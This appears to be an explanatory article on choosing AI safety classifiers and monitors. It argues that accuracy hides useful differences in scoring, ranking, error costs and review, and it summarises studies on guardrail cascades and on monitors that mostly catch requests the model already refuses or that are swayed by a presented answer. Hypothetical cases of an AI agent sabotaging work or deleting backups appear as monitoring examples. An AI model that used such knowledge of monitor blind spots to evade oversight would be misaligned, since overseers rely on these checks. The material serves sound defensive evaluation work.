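# Choosing Safety Classifiers and Monitors When Accuracy Hides Useful Improvements

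## How safety classifiers are scored and compared

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a piece of content, such as a prompt, a chatbot's reply or a social media post, is harmful under a given policy. Companies that run AI products place these classifiers, often called "guardrail models", around the main model. One may screen what users type, and another what the model answers. A monitor is a classifier that watches an AI system while it runs. It may read the system's outputs, written reasoning, actions or activations (the numbers the network computes internally). People often compare versions of a classifier or monitor by accuracy, the share of items that get the right verdict, but some useful improvements leave accuracy unchanged.

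### From score to action

A classifier usually starts by giving each item a score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free service that screens text and images, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The service returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. The frame gets 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it for violence but not for graphic violence.

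A classifier turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold τ. It flags item x when the score s(x) ≥ τ and lets it pass otherwise. Lowering τ catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

After the verdict, the operator decides whether to block the item, allow it anyway or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI also mentions intervening with the account that submitted the item, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The company plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so developers' rules based on particular score values may need recalibration later.

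The operator can also pass the item to a larger model that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A small classifier screens every exchange between user and model and flags about 10% of the traffic. A more accurate classifier then checks the flagged exchanges, and only a flag from that one leads to a refusal. The two stages need different thresholds because a false alarm at the first wastes some computing time, while one at the second means a refusal for an innocent user. The team therefore set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

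In the final version of the system, a linear probe does the first screening. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which discusses cascades of the same type, traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negatives.

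Some classifiers don't output a score directly. A guardrail built on a language model typically writes a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to a verdict at a fixed threshold. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for a local linguistic context, recovers a score from the probability that the model gave to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. This score makes the threshold adjustable.

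### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The counts below come from *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether a reply materially helped with a harmful request. To check this judge, one of the paper's authors labelled 624 replies by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| | Reply is harmful | Reply is benign |
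|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | catch (true positive): 363 | false alarm (false positive): 6 |
| **Judge lets it pass** | miss (false negative): 3 | correct pass (true negative): 252 |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts. The next table defines them and gives their values for the judge. It also gives their values for an imagined stream of 1,000 items, 10 of them harmful, for the same judge and for a classifier that never flags anything. The judge's values for the imagined stream assume that its error rates carry over from the 624 replies, which they may not in practice.

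| Measure | Definition | Judge, 624 replies | Judge, 1,000 items, 10 harmful | Flagging nothing, same 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | harmful items ÷ all items | 58.7% | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all items | 98.6% | 97.7% | 99% |
| Catch rate (recall) | catches ÷ harmful items | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ harmful items | 0.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ benign items | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
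| Precision | catches ÷ flagged items | 98.4% | 30% | undefined |
| F1 | 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate) | 98.8% | 46% | 0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, so it is high only when both are high. Correct passes do not affect it. Some comparisons also report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

The last column shows the best-known fault of accuracy. Of the 1,000 items, 990 are benign, so a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate without catching a single harmful item. The judge would catch practically all ten harmful items, but its accuracy is lower, at 97.7%, because it also raises about 23 false alarms. Its precision falls from 98.4% to 30% only because harmful items are rarer.

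This fault comes from rarity, and anyone who looks at the catch rate alongside the accuracy will notice it. The fault that matters below is different and exists at any prevalence. Accuracy depends only on the number of errors, so if a new version of a classifier makes as many errors as the old one, its accuracy is the same, even if it is better in some way its operator cares about.

### Where someone has to choose

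Before a company chooses between guardrail products, the developer of each product has already chosen between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026), which deals with image classifiers rather than safety, uses the simplest way to choose. Its training procedure minimises log loss, a penalty on the probabilities the model gives, but saves the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data, without considering those probabilities.

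*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares checkpoints of a safety classifier by F1. Across six tasks, the checkpoint with the highest F1 on validation data scored at most 0.019 below the best checkpoint on the test data. The researchers nevertheless kept a checkpoint that balanced old and new tasks, since later checkpoints were better at detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) but worse at the tasks the classifier had learnt first.

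When a language model acts as the judge, evaluators can also choose how to word its instructions. *When Do Model Internals Help?* lists the accuracy, false alarms and misses of different judging rubrics on the 624 hand-labelled replies. A single reply changes accuracy by 0.16 percentage points, so two good rubrics can easily have the same or nearly the same accuracy.

The last kind of choice is whether to replace a classifier already in use with a retrained version. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail where software makes this decision. After each round of training, the system computes the new version's F1 on the new type of threat and its largest drop in F1 on any earlier type. A version that meets the deployment thresholds replaces the current one. One that falls short may go through a further stage of training, which mainly rewards correct labels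 and penalises misses more heavily than false alarms, before being tested against the same thresholds. The greater seriousness of misses is therefore built into the extra training, but it affects the F1-based release decision only to the extent that the thresholds reflect it.

Developers announce updates in similar terms. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average area under the precision-recall curve on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarises precision and catch rate over all thresholds. The document claims better accuracy across forty languages for the latest update.

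### What the comparisons report

The broadest evidence on which metrics researchers use to score classifiers comes from machine learning in general. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health) conferences. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to pick out the papers with binary classifiers and list the metrics in each.

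| Metric | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUROC | below 25% | below 25% | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one (in the health papers, that a random patient with the condition scores above a random patient without it). Among proper scoring rules, which evaluate the stated probabilities themselves, the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%.

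A stronger model from the same family reviewed the papers with binary classifiers and confirmed the pattern, and the researchers checked a few by hand. They found that the labels for accuracy and AUROC were good, while those for precision and recall sometimes required judgement. The large gap between mentions of accuracy and mentions of log loss is unlikely to be an artefact of the method. However, the survey only counts the metrics that papers mention, and a paper can mention accuracy without using it to choose a model. The survey also didn't look at safety classifiers separately.

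Recent papers on guardrails rely more on F1. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with "unsafe" as the positive class. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and the area under the precision-recall curve as its main metrics. It separately examines calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, using the Brier score and log loss. It sets the threshold at 0.5 because tuning it would require knowing the ratio of harmful to benign items, which is often unknown in real use. *ExpGuard* (2026), on guardrails for finance, health care and law, treats F1 as too coarse for these fields and adds the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, and the catch rate when false alarms are limited to 1% or 5% of benign items. These few papers cannot establish how common each practice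 is, but they show that more informative measures are available to guardrail developers and that F1 tends to remain the main one.

A buyer is more likely to meet a public comparison of products. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is one, by a firm that benchmarks AI models. The firm produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guardrail models are among those tested, and says that it carried out the analysis independently. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

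- WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some written by people.
- ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic.
- XSTest supplied 450 handmade prompts, of which 250 are safe but often contain words that suggest danger.

The models answered in different formats, some with a word and others with structured data, so Artificial Analysis reduced every answer to "safe" or "unsafe" and compared it with the dataset's label. The headline figure is the average of the three F1 values, with each dataset weighted equally so that ToxicChat does not dominate. Artificial Analysis also reports the average catch rate and charts catch rate against specificity, because F1 alone does not show which kind of error a model makes. It sensibly advises that a consumer chat product may prefer high specificity, while a clinical tool may prefer a high catch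 rate.

This design limits what a buyer can learn from the headline result in two ways. First, F1 depends on prevalence. A hypothetical guardrail that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of benign ones has an F1 of about 0.70 at ToxicChat's 7% prevalence and about 0.92 at XSTest's 44%. An average over such datasets describes a mixture of traffic that no particular product has. Second, the comparison reduces each product's output to one of two labels. OpenAI's moderation service, one of the products tested, returns thirteen scores for each item, but the quality comparison uses only a single label. A product whose scores would allow a much better choice of threshold, or of items for human review, scores no higher unless its verdicts at the default threshold are also better.

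Software defaults also encourage the use of accuracy. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library for Python, a classifier's "score" method returns its accuracy. Lorentzen (2025), in *SLEP025*, formally proposed changing this to a rescaled Brier score, which compares a model's squared error with that of a forecast that always predicts the average. He objected that the convenient default had led to "blind usage", that accuracy is not a strictly proper scoring rule, and that the library's version hard-codes a threshold of 50%. A transition of about two years would have given users time to adapt. The proposal also acknowledged that keeping the default would avoid breaking users' code and require no work. It is dated 7 December 2025 and is now marked "Rejected".

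Scikit-learn's developers did adopt a narrower change. In the release notes for *Version 1.9* (2026), they announce that LogisticRegressionCV will switch its default criterion from accuracy to log loss in version 1.11. This tool fits one common type of classifier at several settings and keeps the setting with the best score. The developers explain that logistic regression already minimises log loss in training.

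## Improvements that leave the number of errors unchanged

A hidden improvement is a change to a classifier that leaves its error count, and so its accuracy, the same but means the operator can get better results from it in some decision, such as where to set the threshold or which items to send to a reviewer. The same change may therefore help one operator and do nothing for another.

### Ten items and two monitors

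Suppose two monitors, A and B, score the same ten items. The scores are invented, and ten items would be far too few for choosing a real monitor.

| Item | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Harmful 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Benign 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Benign 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Benign 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Benign 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
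| Benign 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Benign 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both monitors miss the fourth harmful item and raise a false alarm on the first benign one. They therefore have the same accuracy, 80%, and the same list of errors. Their results differ only at other thresholds.

| Threshold | A: misses + false alarms | B: misses + false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
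| 0.40 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

B makes fewer errors than A at every threshold between 0.05 and 0.95, except from just above 0.45 to 0.55, a range that includes the common default of 0.5. An operator using B can lower the threshold to 0.40 and catch the fourth harmful item without any new false alarms. With A, the same change adds two false alarms and catches no more harmful items.

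### Changes in the scores and the verdicts

Scores can move closer to the right value, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one, without crossing the threshold. All ten of B's scores are closer than A's. The second benign item, for example, gets 0.45 from A and 0.20 from B, so both let it pass at a threshold of 0.5. But an operator who lowers the threshold to 0.40 during a wave of attacks would block it with A and not with B. An operator who combines the score with other evidence, such as an account's history, also has a more accurate score to work with. Scoring rules such as the Brier score and log loss can detect such changes.

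A new version can also rank harmful items above benign ones more consistently. Suppose a classifier gives two harmful items scores of 0.90 and 0.30, and two benign items 0.40 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, it makes one error by missing the second harmful item. A new version raises that item to 0.40 and lowers the first benign item to 0.30. It still makes one error at 0.5, but a threshold of 0.35 now separates harmful from benign items completely, which no threshold did before. A classifier can rank items perfectly even if its scores are poor estimates of probability, for example by giving every harmful item 0.51 and every benign item 0.49. In the ten-item example, A scores the harmful item higher in 17 of the 24 pairs of a harmful and a benign item, and B does so in 23. Those shares, 0.71 and 0.96, are the monitors' AUROC.

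In a third case, the new version changes some verdicts, exchanging misses for an equal number of false alarms. Suppose the old version misses two of four harmful items and flags none of six benign ones, while the new version catches all four and flags two of the six. Both are 80% accurate, so which is better depends only on how much harm each kind of error does. An operator watching an AI agent for sabotage would probably prefer the new version, because a missed act of sabotage does more harm than a needless check. A shop whose chatbot turns away a customer at every false alarm might prefer the old one.

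Finally, a classifier's confidence can become a better guide to which verdicts are doubtful. One simple measure of confidence is the distance between the score and the threshold. Suppose reviewers have time to check two of the ten items and choose those with scores nearest to 0.5. With A, they check the items at 0.55 and 0.45, which A had already classified correctly, so its two errors remain. With B, the two nearest items are its two errors, so no errors remain if the reviewers judge them correctly. A's missed item has a score of 0.10, the lowest A gives, so reviewers would reach it last or never.

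A classifier's confidence can improve even when the ordering of its scores stays the same. Suppose a classifier flags items that score above 0.5, and it gives two harmful items 0.55 and 0.40 and two benign items 0.30 and 0.10. A reviewer who only has time to check the item closest to the threshold sees the one at 0.55, which the classifier flagged correctly. If a new version gives that item 0.90 and changes nothing else, the reviewer instead sees the harmful item at 0.40, which both versions miss.

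### Errors that another safeguard handles

A monitor is seldom the only safeguard, since the model behind it may also refuse harmful requests. Two monitors that make the same number of errors can therefore differ in how many harmful replies get through. Suppose an old and a new monitor each miss two harmful requests. If the model answers both requests that the old monitor misses but refuses both that the new one misses, switching to the new monitor reduces the number of harmful replies from two to zero.

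Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, proposed measuring such improvements by the monitor's catch rate on harmful requests that the model would answer. The evaluator samples eight replies to each request from the model, and a set of judge models labels each reply. A request counts as answered if at least one reply complies. The evaluator then calculates the monitor's catch rate separately for answered and refused requests, using the same threshold for both.

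Karne applied the measure to 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. The main target model was Gemma-4-31B-IT. Four of the seven monitors were text guards, which read only the request, and the other three read the target model's activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. The figures below are for indirectly worded requests, of which the model answered 340 and refused 307.

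| Monitor | Catch rate, all 647 | Catch rate, refused | Catch rate, answered | Refused ÷ answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

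Every monitor did worse on the requests that the model would answer. Which monitor looks better can also depend on which requests are counted. The attention probe caught 45% of the 647 requests and Qwen3Guard caught 40%, but Qwen3Guard caught slightly more of the answered ones, 26% against 22%. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only about a fifth of the answered requests.

Adding more monitors did not solve the problem. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. The best single monitor let 153 of these through. All seven together, with thresholds that kept their joint false-alarm rate at 1%, let 184 through. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Karne, the model and its monitors fail on the same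 requests because they all treat openly stated harm as the sign of danger.

The measure assumes that a catch adds nothing if the model would have refused anyway, but flags on refused requests are still useful to an operator who uses them to find and suspend abusive accounts. The measure also counts a request as refused when all eight sampled replies are refusals. A model that answers a request once in twenty tries has about a two-in-three chance of refusing all eight times. The study covered only single requests in English. Its main results held for a second target model, Qwen3-32B, but the catch rate on answered requests depends on both the monitor and the model, so an operator has to measure it again after changing the model. Karne estimates that this takes a few thousand sampled replies and a judge.

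### Alarms raised for the right reason

Two monitors can flag the same item for different reasons. Suppose both flag a log in which an AI agent deleted a company's backups. The old monitor cites a harmless command containing the word "kill", and the new one cites the deletion. The verdicts are the same, but someone responding to the new monitor's alarm looks in the right place. The old monitor may also miss the next deletion if the log doesn't contain "kill".

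*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured verdicts and reasons separately. Three language models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The researchers labelled whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first false one. They found that 130 solutions had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error on the way. Eight language models, one of which had also written some of the solutions, then acted as monitors and had to say whether a solution contained an error and, if so, at which step it began.

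Each monitor read the solutions once without the correct answer and once with it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when the monitors had the answer. The share of faulty solutions in which they correctly identified the step with the error rose from 0.261 to 0.379. Because these measures have different chance levels, the raw increases are not directly comparable. After rescaling so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, balanced accuracy more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.59, while the score for locating the error rose by about half, from 0.20 to 0.31.

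Much of the improvement in verdicts came from comparing answers. The catch rate rose by 0.299 on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty argument, it changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). Yeadon and colleagues also scored a rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer is wrong, regardless of the reasoning. The rule's balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than the monitors' average, although it locates no errors and misses all 24 solutions with faulty arguments and right answers.

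In a further test, seven of the monitors were given the same solutions with a wrong answer presented as correct. When this answer matched the wrong answer in a faulty solution, the share of faulty solutions they flagged fell by 65.9 percentage points compared with when they were given the true answer. When it contradicted an error-free solution, the share of error-free solutions they flagged rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of these new false alarms, the monitor reported an error in a step of the argument, not in the conclusion. A monitor that flags a solution because the answers differ can therefore report a reasoning error that does not exist.

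The evidence about errors in solutions that reach the right answer is limited. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24 cases, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels. Labellers also find it hard to identify the first false step. When human annotators and a pair of debating language models both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time. On the 19 solutions where all the labels agreed, knowing the answer raised exact location from 0.382 to 0.632, a larger gain than in the full set. The errors were ordinary mistakes, so the study does not measure how often monitors would miss deliberate sabotage.

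### Better for every decision

Each kind of improvement above depends on a particular use of the classifier. A stricter definition requires one classifier to be at least as good as another for every use. The statistician David Blackwell developed this idea in papers from 1951 and 1953, and *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) extended it to forecasts with inaccurate probabilities.

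A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a payoff u(a, y) for each action a and outcome y. For a safety classifier, y is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is benign. A decision-maker who takes a stated probability p at face value chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0). One predictor is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if it gives at least as high an average payoff in every decision problem.

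Blackwell's order applies to perfectly calibrated predictors. For example, 80% of the items that such a predictor gives a 0.8 probability of being harmful are harmful. Let F(p) be the share of a predictor's predictions at or below p, and let S(t) be the area under F from 0 to t. Predictor μ is more informative than predictor ν if and only if S(t) is at least as large for μ as for ν at every t between 0 and 1. Roughly, the more informative predictor gives more probabilities near 0 and 1 while remaining calibrated.

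The order is partial because one calibrated predictor may be better than another for some decisions and worse for others. The order also doesn't measure how much better a predictor is. Feng and colleagues therefore defined the informativeness gap of μ over ν as the largest payoff advantage that μ offers over ν in any decision problem where |u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)| is at most 1 for every action a. Without this limit, scaling up the payoffs could make any advantage arbitrarily large. The gap is also defined for miscalibrated predictors. If the gap of μ over ν is positive and the gap of ν over μ is zero, then μ is at least as good for every decision and better for some.

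Checking every decision problem sounds impossible, but the researchers proved a formula that needs only a search over one threshold t. For a set of n scored items it simplifies to

gap(μ, ν) = (2/n) × max over t of {[t·N_μ(t) − H_μ(t)] − [t·N_ν(t) − H_ν(t)]},

where N(t) is the number of items with a score of at most t and H(t) is the number of harmful items among them.

In the ten-item example, with the scores taken as probabilities, the gap of B over A is 0.32 and the gap of A over B is 0. B's advantage is largest at a threshold just below 0.30, which suits an operator who assigns a loss of about 0.6 to a false alarm and about 1.4 to a miss. At this threshold, A raises four false alarms and misses one harmful item, for a total loss of 3.8. B raises one false alarm, for a loss of 0.6. The difference is 3.2, or 0.32 per item. Comparing accuracy at 0.5 is the same comparison made only at t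 = 0.5, where both errors have a loss of 1 and the two monitors tie.

Calibration alone does not make a predictor informative. In an example from Feng and colleagues, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. Another correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the other days, it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but at least as good for every decision.

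The researchers also compared four language models as forecasters of weather and Bitcoin prices. In one case, the Brier score and a calibration measure ranked two models in opposite orders, and in another the models nearly tied on both. Each time, one model was clearly better by the informativeness gap. They then tested six common methods of recalibrating scores. Several reduced the calibration error but made the forecasts less useful, as measured by the gap, in a substantial fraction of tasks.

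The gap is calculated as if decision-makers trust the scores as they are. An operator who tunes the threshold on local data may lose less from a miscalibrated classifier than the gap indicates. The researchers proved that any measure of this type that correctly identifies the more useful predictor must be discontinuous, so a tiny change in scores can sometimes change the result abruptly. The payoffs depend only on the action and the outcome, not on the reasons for an alarm. To account for another safeguard, y can be defined as 1 only for harmful requests that the model would answer.

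### Discriminancy: how often a metric breaks ties

Discriminancy compares the metrics used to judge classifiers, whereas Blackwell's order compares the classifiers themselves. Ling, Huang and Zhang (2003) introduced it in *AUC* when arguing that AUROC is a better measure than accuracy. A metric f is strictly more discriminating than a metric g if some pairs of classifiers tie on g but not on f, and no pair ties on f but not on g. The paper gives the example of student marks, where 91 and 93 may earn the same letter grade.

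Ling and colleagues' main example has two classifiers and ten items, five of them positive (in safety terms, harmful). Each classifier flags its five highest-scoring items and makes one miss and one false alarm, so both are 80% accurate. The first classifier ranks the two misclassified items side by side in the middle, and its AUROC is 24/25. The second ranks the missed item at the very bottom and the false alarm at the very top, and its AUROC is 16/25. These are the highest and lowest AUROCs possible in this setup at 80% accuracy. Ling and colleagues proved that with equal numbers of positive and negative items and a cut in the middle of the ranking, a classifier with accuracy r has an AUROC between r² and 1 − (1 − r)².

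Their paper also includes exceptions. One classifier has an AUROC of 21/25 but makes 40% errors, while another has an AUROC of 16/25 and makes only 20%. Two further classifiers have the same AUROC but accuracies of 60% and 40%. Neither metric is therefore strictly more discriminating, so the researchers compared metrics by counting pairs of classifiers. The degree of discriminancy of metric f over metric g is the number of pairs that f separates and g ties, divided by the number that g separates and f ties. The degree of consistency is the proportion of pairs separated by both metrics that they rank in the same order. The researchers call f better than g if the degree of discriminancy is above 1 and the degree of consistency is above 0.5.

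One study compared all possible rankings of balanced test sets with 4 to 16 items. For ten items, 9,416 pairs of rankings had the same accuracy but different AUROC, and 618 had the same AUROC but different accuracy. The ratio of these counts, called discriminancy, was 15.2. Where both metrics differed within a pair, they agreed on the better ranking in 19,742 cases and disagreed in 766, so the share of agreement, called consistency, was 0.963. For sixteen items, discriminancy was 18.9 and consistency was 0.935.

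The proof and the counts apply only to balanced sets, but harmful items are usually rare in real traffic. *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization* (Cortes and Mohri, 2003) found that average AUROC rises with accuracy, but that individual values vary noticeably around the average when the classes are uneven or the error rate is high. Equal accuracy can therefore hide differences in ranking on uneven data too, though the ratio of 15 or 19 to 1 may not hold there. That ratio also gives every possible ranking the same weight, and two checkpoints from one training run are unlikely to differ as much as two rankings drawn at random.

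A metric can also separate more pairs without measuring anything useful. Suppose a metric ranks classifiers by accuracy and breaks ties by the alphabetical order of their names. It counts as better than accuracy by the definition, because it agrees with accuracy wherever accuracy separates two classifiers and leaves no ties. Random variation in a small test set can break ties just as arbitrarily. KDnuggets' *AUC* (2010), a short commentary on a data-mining news site, cites simulations by Hanczar and colleagues with up to 1,000 observations in which AUROC estimates were less accurate than plain error estimates. High discriminancy is a reason to consider a metric, but the operator still needs to know which decision the extra distinctions would improve.

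### The argument against selecting by accuracy

The case against choosing a classifier by accuracy alone has five premises.

1. Candidates with equally many errors always tie on accuracy. This is true by definition.
2. Candidates with equally many errors can differ in other ways. The ten-item example is enough to prove that this is possible. At 80% accuracy on a balanced set, AUROC alone can be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96.
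3. At least one of these differences affects the operator's results. This depends on how the operator uses the classifier. Anthropic's cascade needs different thresholds at its two stages, and OpenAI warns developers that updates may force them to recalibrate rules based on its scores. In both cases, performance at more than one threshold matters.
4. Candidates are often close enough in accuracy for the other differences to decide the choice. On the 624 hand-labelled replies in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, the standard error at 98.6% accuracy is about 0.5 percentage points, or three replies, so judging rubrics that differ by one or two replies are practically tied. If one candidate makes half as many errors as the other, hidden differences will matter less often.
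5. Some other metric can detect the difference reliably with the data available. This premise is the easiest to doubt. A test set may contain too few harmful items to measure ordering well, and labels for the right reason are expensive and disputed, as the physics solutions showed.

If all five hold, an operator who compares classifiers only by accuracy will sometimes leave the choice between a better and a worse one to chance. This does not mean that accuracy is useless or that any one metric should replace it.

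The less useful monitor can also have the higher accuracy. Suppose a developer changes monitor A so that the first benign item scores 0.49 instead of 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, the new version makes one error and is 90% accurate, while B is still 80% accurate. But an operator who must catch all four harmful items would have to lower the new version's threshold to 0.10, which would also flag all six benign items. With B, a threshold of 0.45 catches all four harmful items with one false alarm.

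### Is an improvement that changes no verdict worth anything?

A change to a classifier can be useful even if it alters none of the verdicts, because it can improve how the classifier ranks items. Ling and colleagues answered the objection that classifiers "only classify examples" by pointing out that most also produce probability estimates, which many applications use for ranking. A company may, for instance, want to send an offer only to the customers most likely to buy. Ling and colleagues added that in earlier work, classifiers trained for better ranking were also more accurate than classifiers trained for accuracy. That result supports training for ranking, but it doesn't show that a better ranking has value when the verdicts stay the same.

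The objection is correct under certain conditions. If the operator's total result is a sum over items, and each item's contribution depends only on its verdict and its true label, then two versions with identical verdicts give identical results. The wider claim, that equal error counts mean equal value, needs four conditions:

- The threshold never changes. An operator who might lower it from 0.5 to 0.40 has reason to prefer B.
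- Every error costs the same. Otherwise it matters whether the errors are misses or false alarms, and whether another safeguard would have prevented the harm.
- Nobody reviews doubtful items. With two reviews, A still makes two errors and B none.
- The operator makes no other use of the score or of the stated reason. Such uses include passing the item to a larger model, adding up scores for an account, and investigating the alarm.

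Keeping the threshold at 0.5 is not enough to meet the first condition, because the scores may shift when the developer updates the model or users start writing differently. In the ten-item example, A makes four errors if every score rises by 0.10 and three if every score falls by 0.10, while B makes one in either case. Identical verdicts on a test set also don't guarantee identical verdicts on later items.

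Most of the arrangements in the previous section do not meet the conditions, though a small automatic filter that has one fixed setting and records only "safe" or "unsafe" may come close. The objection still applies to some changes even when the operator uses the scores. If monitor A gave the fourth harmful item 0.17 instead of 0.10, that item would rank above one more benign item, and the AUROC would rise from 0.71 to 0.75. But to catch it, the operator would also have to flag five of the six benign items. An operator gains nothing from the change if they would never set the threshold that low and their reviewers would never reach an item with such a low score.

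## Error costs and the scoring rules built from them

An operator who knows how bad each kind of error is can compare classifiers by the total cost of their errors instead of the number of errors. If the operator is unsure how bad each kind is, they can average the total cost over the possible values. The Brier score and log loss are both averages of this kind.

### Costs at a single threshold

Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs matters for choosing a classifier, so making them add up to 1 is just a convenient scale. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, c is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.1 for k = 9. With prevalence π, the expected cost per item at threshold τ is

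R(τ) = c × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × π × miss rate.

On a test set of n items, this equals (c × false alarms + (1 − c) × misses) ÷ n.

Flores and colleagues take their cost model from Angstrom's 1922 paper on weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the storm comes, and an unannounced storm costs L. Compared with a perfect forecast, a false alarm wastes C and a miss wastes L − C. Dividing both by L gives c = C/L and 1 − c. The model suits a guardrail that sends flagged items to a reviewer, who spends about as long on a harmless item as on a harmful one. It is less suited to a guardrail that refuses requests, because a refusal costs the operator something only if the user was innocent. The formula can still represent such costs, but Flores and colleagues warn that comparisons between different values of c are then no longer meaningful.

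Suppose an item is harmful with probability p. Flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and letting it pass has an expected loss of p(1 − c). Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p)c ≤ p(1 − c), which simplifies to p ≥ c. An operator with a calibrated classifier should therefore set the threshold at c. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1, so the operator should flag every item with at least a 10% chance of being harmful.

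This works even if the classifier isn't calibrated everywhere. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for a single threshold c, it is enough that items scoring above c are harmful with probability above c and items scoring below c are harmful with probability below c.

They also show how to correct scores when prevalence changes, which matters for safety classifiers because test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic. The operator multiplies the odds of each score by the odds of the new prevalence and divides by the odds of the old one. Suppose a classifier calibrated on a test set that is half harmful gives an item a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic that is 1% harmful, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 0.083. An operator for whom a miss is ten times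 as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/11, about 0.091, and should let this item pass. The correction assumes that harmful items look the same in both settings, and that benign items do too.

Accuracy corresponds to c = 1/2. Both errors then cost 1/2, so R is half the share of wrong verdicts, and accuracy equals 1 − 2R. Someone who selects a classifier by accuracy implicitly decides that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The statistician Frank Harrell objects in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that a classifier that outputs only labels takes this decision away from the person who bears the costs.

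### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers use an equivalent measure called net benefit, which counts catches and subtracts false alarms at an exchange rate set by the threshold:

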